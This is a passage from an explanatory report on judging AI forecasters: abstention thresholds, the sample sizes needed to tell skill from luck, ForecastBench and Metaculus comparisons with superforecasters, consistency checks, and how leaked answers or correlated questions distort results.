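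This training compares the model's responses to each question with one another, which may be part of the difficulty. If all the responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which responses the training favors. At least one response must be an abstention for the penalty to teach the model to abstain.

Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the small open models, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold absent from its training, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions at each higher threshold. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

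### When the questions change

Programs that apply the threshold from outside also have a weakness because they depend on a record of past answers. Terven and colleagues built both the correction and the judge from TriviaQA, and neither scored above zero on NQ-Open. Some of the apparent errors came from the grading, which accepted only answers that matched a list. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 marked wrong were right. With those grades corrected, the judge scored −0.004 on NQ-Open, which is still not evidence that it does better than declining every question.

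Moon found that how well a correction transfers between two datasets depends on which one it was learned on. A correction learned on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below declining everything. A correction learned on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than the "I abstain" line. If a developer corrects an assistant's confidence using its record on common medicines, the assistant may therefore remain overconfident about rare ones, for which there are few past answers to learn from.

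## How forecasts of future events are judged

Questions about the future test how a forecaster handles uncertainty more directly than questions with known answers, such as those about medicines or trivia, because the forecaster can't look up or memorize the outcome. Forecasts are also harder to grade. An election result shows who won, but not whether the forecaster's probability was right. Testers therefore score large numbers of forecasts after the events, compare forecasters, or check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another.

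### How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose every event in a test has a true chance of 0.7. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the first forecaster scores better on average, but only slightly.

| | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
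| Says 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Advantage of saying 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

On each question, the better forecaster either gains 0.07 on its rival or loses 0.13. These results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the advantage is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the average advantage. The average advantage over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.092/√n.

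To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed advantage must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the expected advantage has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. The test therefore needs

n = (2.80 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 660 questions

The test would need about 165 questions if the worse forecaster said 0.5 instead of 0.6, and about 2,600 if it said 0.65. In a test of 50 questions, the forecaster that says 0.6 wins if the event happens 32 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 22%.

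This calculation assumes both forecasters answer the same questions, which cancels out much of the luck. If they answered separate sets, each would need about 3,300 questions.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The benchmark uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. Epoch AI describes two types: market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo! Finance. In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions.

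Superforecasters still had a wide lead over AI systems on market questions in spring 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.039 and the best AI system's was about 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

By July, AI systems had nearly caught up with superforecasters. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall on 6 July. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. In the overall comparison, its p-value was 0.41, which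 means that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by this much through luck. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can fail to detect a real difference. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for the AI systems.

The human forecasts are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems were exactly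 as good as the superforecasters, and their luck were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared significantly better at the 5% level.

*The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, compared 527 entries with a simple baseline that submits the market price shown to entrants with each question. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than this baseline and none did significantly better. Copying the price would have been easier and more accurate for those 442, so they weren't using the best method available to them on these questions.

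Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market price. *The copier line* defends leaving out the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters in advance. This is a good defence for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but a weaker one for Cassi's system if people singled it out because it was already near the top of the table.

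### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus puts AI systems and people on the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Each season, it combines the forecasts of the best bots (automated forecasters) into a team and compares that team with a team of its professional forecasters, the Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The comparison is based on the logarithmic score, so on yes-or-no questions, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly four fifths of the probability that the Pros did.

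| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval is calculated from his p-value of 0.935. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported projections that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but the bots closed the gap faster than expected.

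In the spring tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same ones. The Pros were not significantly ahead on average score, but Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie, since the interval is also compatible with a moderate lead for the Pros. The Pros were significantly ahead on questions won. They did better on 64% of the questions, which would have happened less than 1% of the time if each question had been a fair coin toss. However, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average is the better measure for a user who cares about rare, serious errors.

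Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. On 20 August, with some questions still open, an AI system led by 660.6 points to 620.6, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

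The victory is weaker evidence than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. The entrants also aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition matches. The seasonal contests with the Pros are better evidence. They suggest that the best AI systems have come close to expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but don't yet show that the systems are better.

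### What beating every rival shows

As with regret, the result depends on which forecasters are compared, so even a clear win shows only that a forecaster was the best of that group. Suppose events have a true chance of 0.7 and all the other entrants say 0.5. A forecaster who says 0.6 will win over enough questions, scoring 0.22 against 0.25, but that probability is still wrong by 0.1, and a new entrant who said 0.7 would eventually beat it.

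A score doesn't show how much room for improvement is left either. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested its best system on 2,015 past yes-or-no questions between June and August 2026 and reported a Brier score of 0.112, with an interval from 0.103 to 0.120. If every event had a true chance of either 0.87 or 0.13, a system that always stated the right one would score about 0.11, and nobody could expect to do better. But if better research could have made a forecaster nearly certain of most outcomes, 0.112 would be a poor score. Meteorologists estimate that chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts useless after about 15 days, but no one has a comparable figure for elections or wars.

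An AI system that forecasts well on ordinary questions may forecast worse on conditional ones. Anyone choosing between two acts needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of harm if they take two medicines together and the chance if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. It also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional ones. Experts there thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

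### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Consistency checks test whether forecasts contradict one another, which can be done before the events happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built groups of logically related questions and asked a model each one separately. For example, they might ask whether a party will win an election and, in another conversation, whether it will fail to win.

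They measured each inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it, much as in the betting argument. The trader bets in a market that opens at the model's probabilities. If the trader moves an outcome's probability from p to p′ and that outcome happens, the trader earns ln(p′/p), which is a loss if p′ is below p. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and the trader moves both to 0.5. If it rains, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) on the rain question. On the no-rain question, the probability of "no" rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the trader gains ln(0.5/0.4). The net profit is about 0.04, and it is the same if the day stays dry.

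Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee a profit of 0.01 or more. A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 would allow roughly that much. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

Researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of 2024 models to find out whether consistency predicts accuracy. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for six of the checks. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

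| What the probabilities must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| "A" and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A equals its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
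| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With another measure of inconsistency, the correlations for all ten checks together were 0.85 and 0.66. Part of this is because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated less strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to provide some extra information about forecasting, although the sample was small and the models are all now old.

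Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by ignoring the evidence and always answering 50%. By this report's count, such a forecaster passes seven of the ten. The three it fails, which are the last three individual checks in the table, had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its probabilities to remove the profit a trader could make from inconsistencies between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but their accuracy and their consistency on other checks didn't reliably improve. This is compatible with the theorem that small steps towards the nearest coherent credences always reduce error, because the theorem covers the total error over a set of related claims, and the error on the one question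 that a user asked may still rise.

A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. If a model's forecasts are based on the false premise that a country's prime minister has resigned, its probabilities for the next election, the budget and a pending treaty could all be far off. They could still pass consistency checks because they fit together exactly.

Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. They can already compare how consistent different models' forecasts are, but they won't know until then whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

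### Leaked answers

Testers who don't want to wait for outcomes can ask a model about past events and hide everything published since. This is hard to do properly because the model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return a page that has an old date but contains later updates.

A few leaked answers can reverse a ranking. In the first example, the forecaster that said 0.6 had an expected score of 0.22. If it found the answer to one question in 20 and scored 0 on those questions, its expected score would fall to 0.209, slightly better than the 0.21 of the forecaster that stated the true chance every time.

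*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, describes a case in which leaks may have affected the result. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. A later check on different questions failed to reproduce the result. According to the review, it is plausible that the search tool returned articles from after the cutoff, partly because Google had misdated some pages. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had rescaled the model's probabilities to improve its score but not the crowd's. Without rescaling, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

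FutureSearch limits leaks of the answers by having systems search a fixed collection of saved web pages, though this can't remove what a model learned in training. Live tests such as ForecastBench avoid leaks because the answers don't exist yet.

### Questions that resolve together

Both kinds of test can contain correlated questions. A surprise election result may settle ten questions about cabinet posts and tax bills at once, so a forecaster who was lucky about the election will look skilled on all ten.

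Suppose the 660 questions in the earlier calculation came in 66 groups of ten, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.5. They would provide as much information as 660 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 120 independent questions. The chance of detecting the better forecaster would fall from 80% to about 22%. A tester who treated the questions as independent would also report a margin of error less than half its true size, and so would too often attribute a chance difference in scores to skill.
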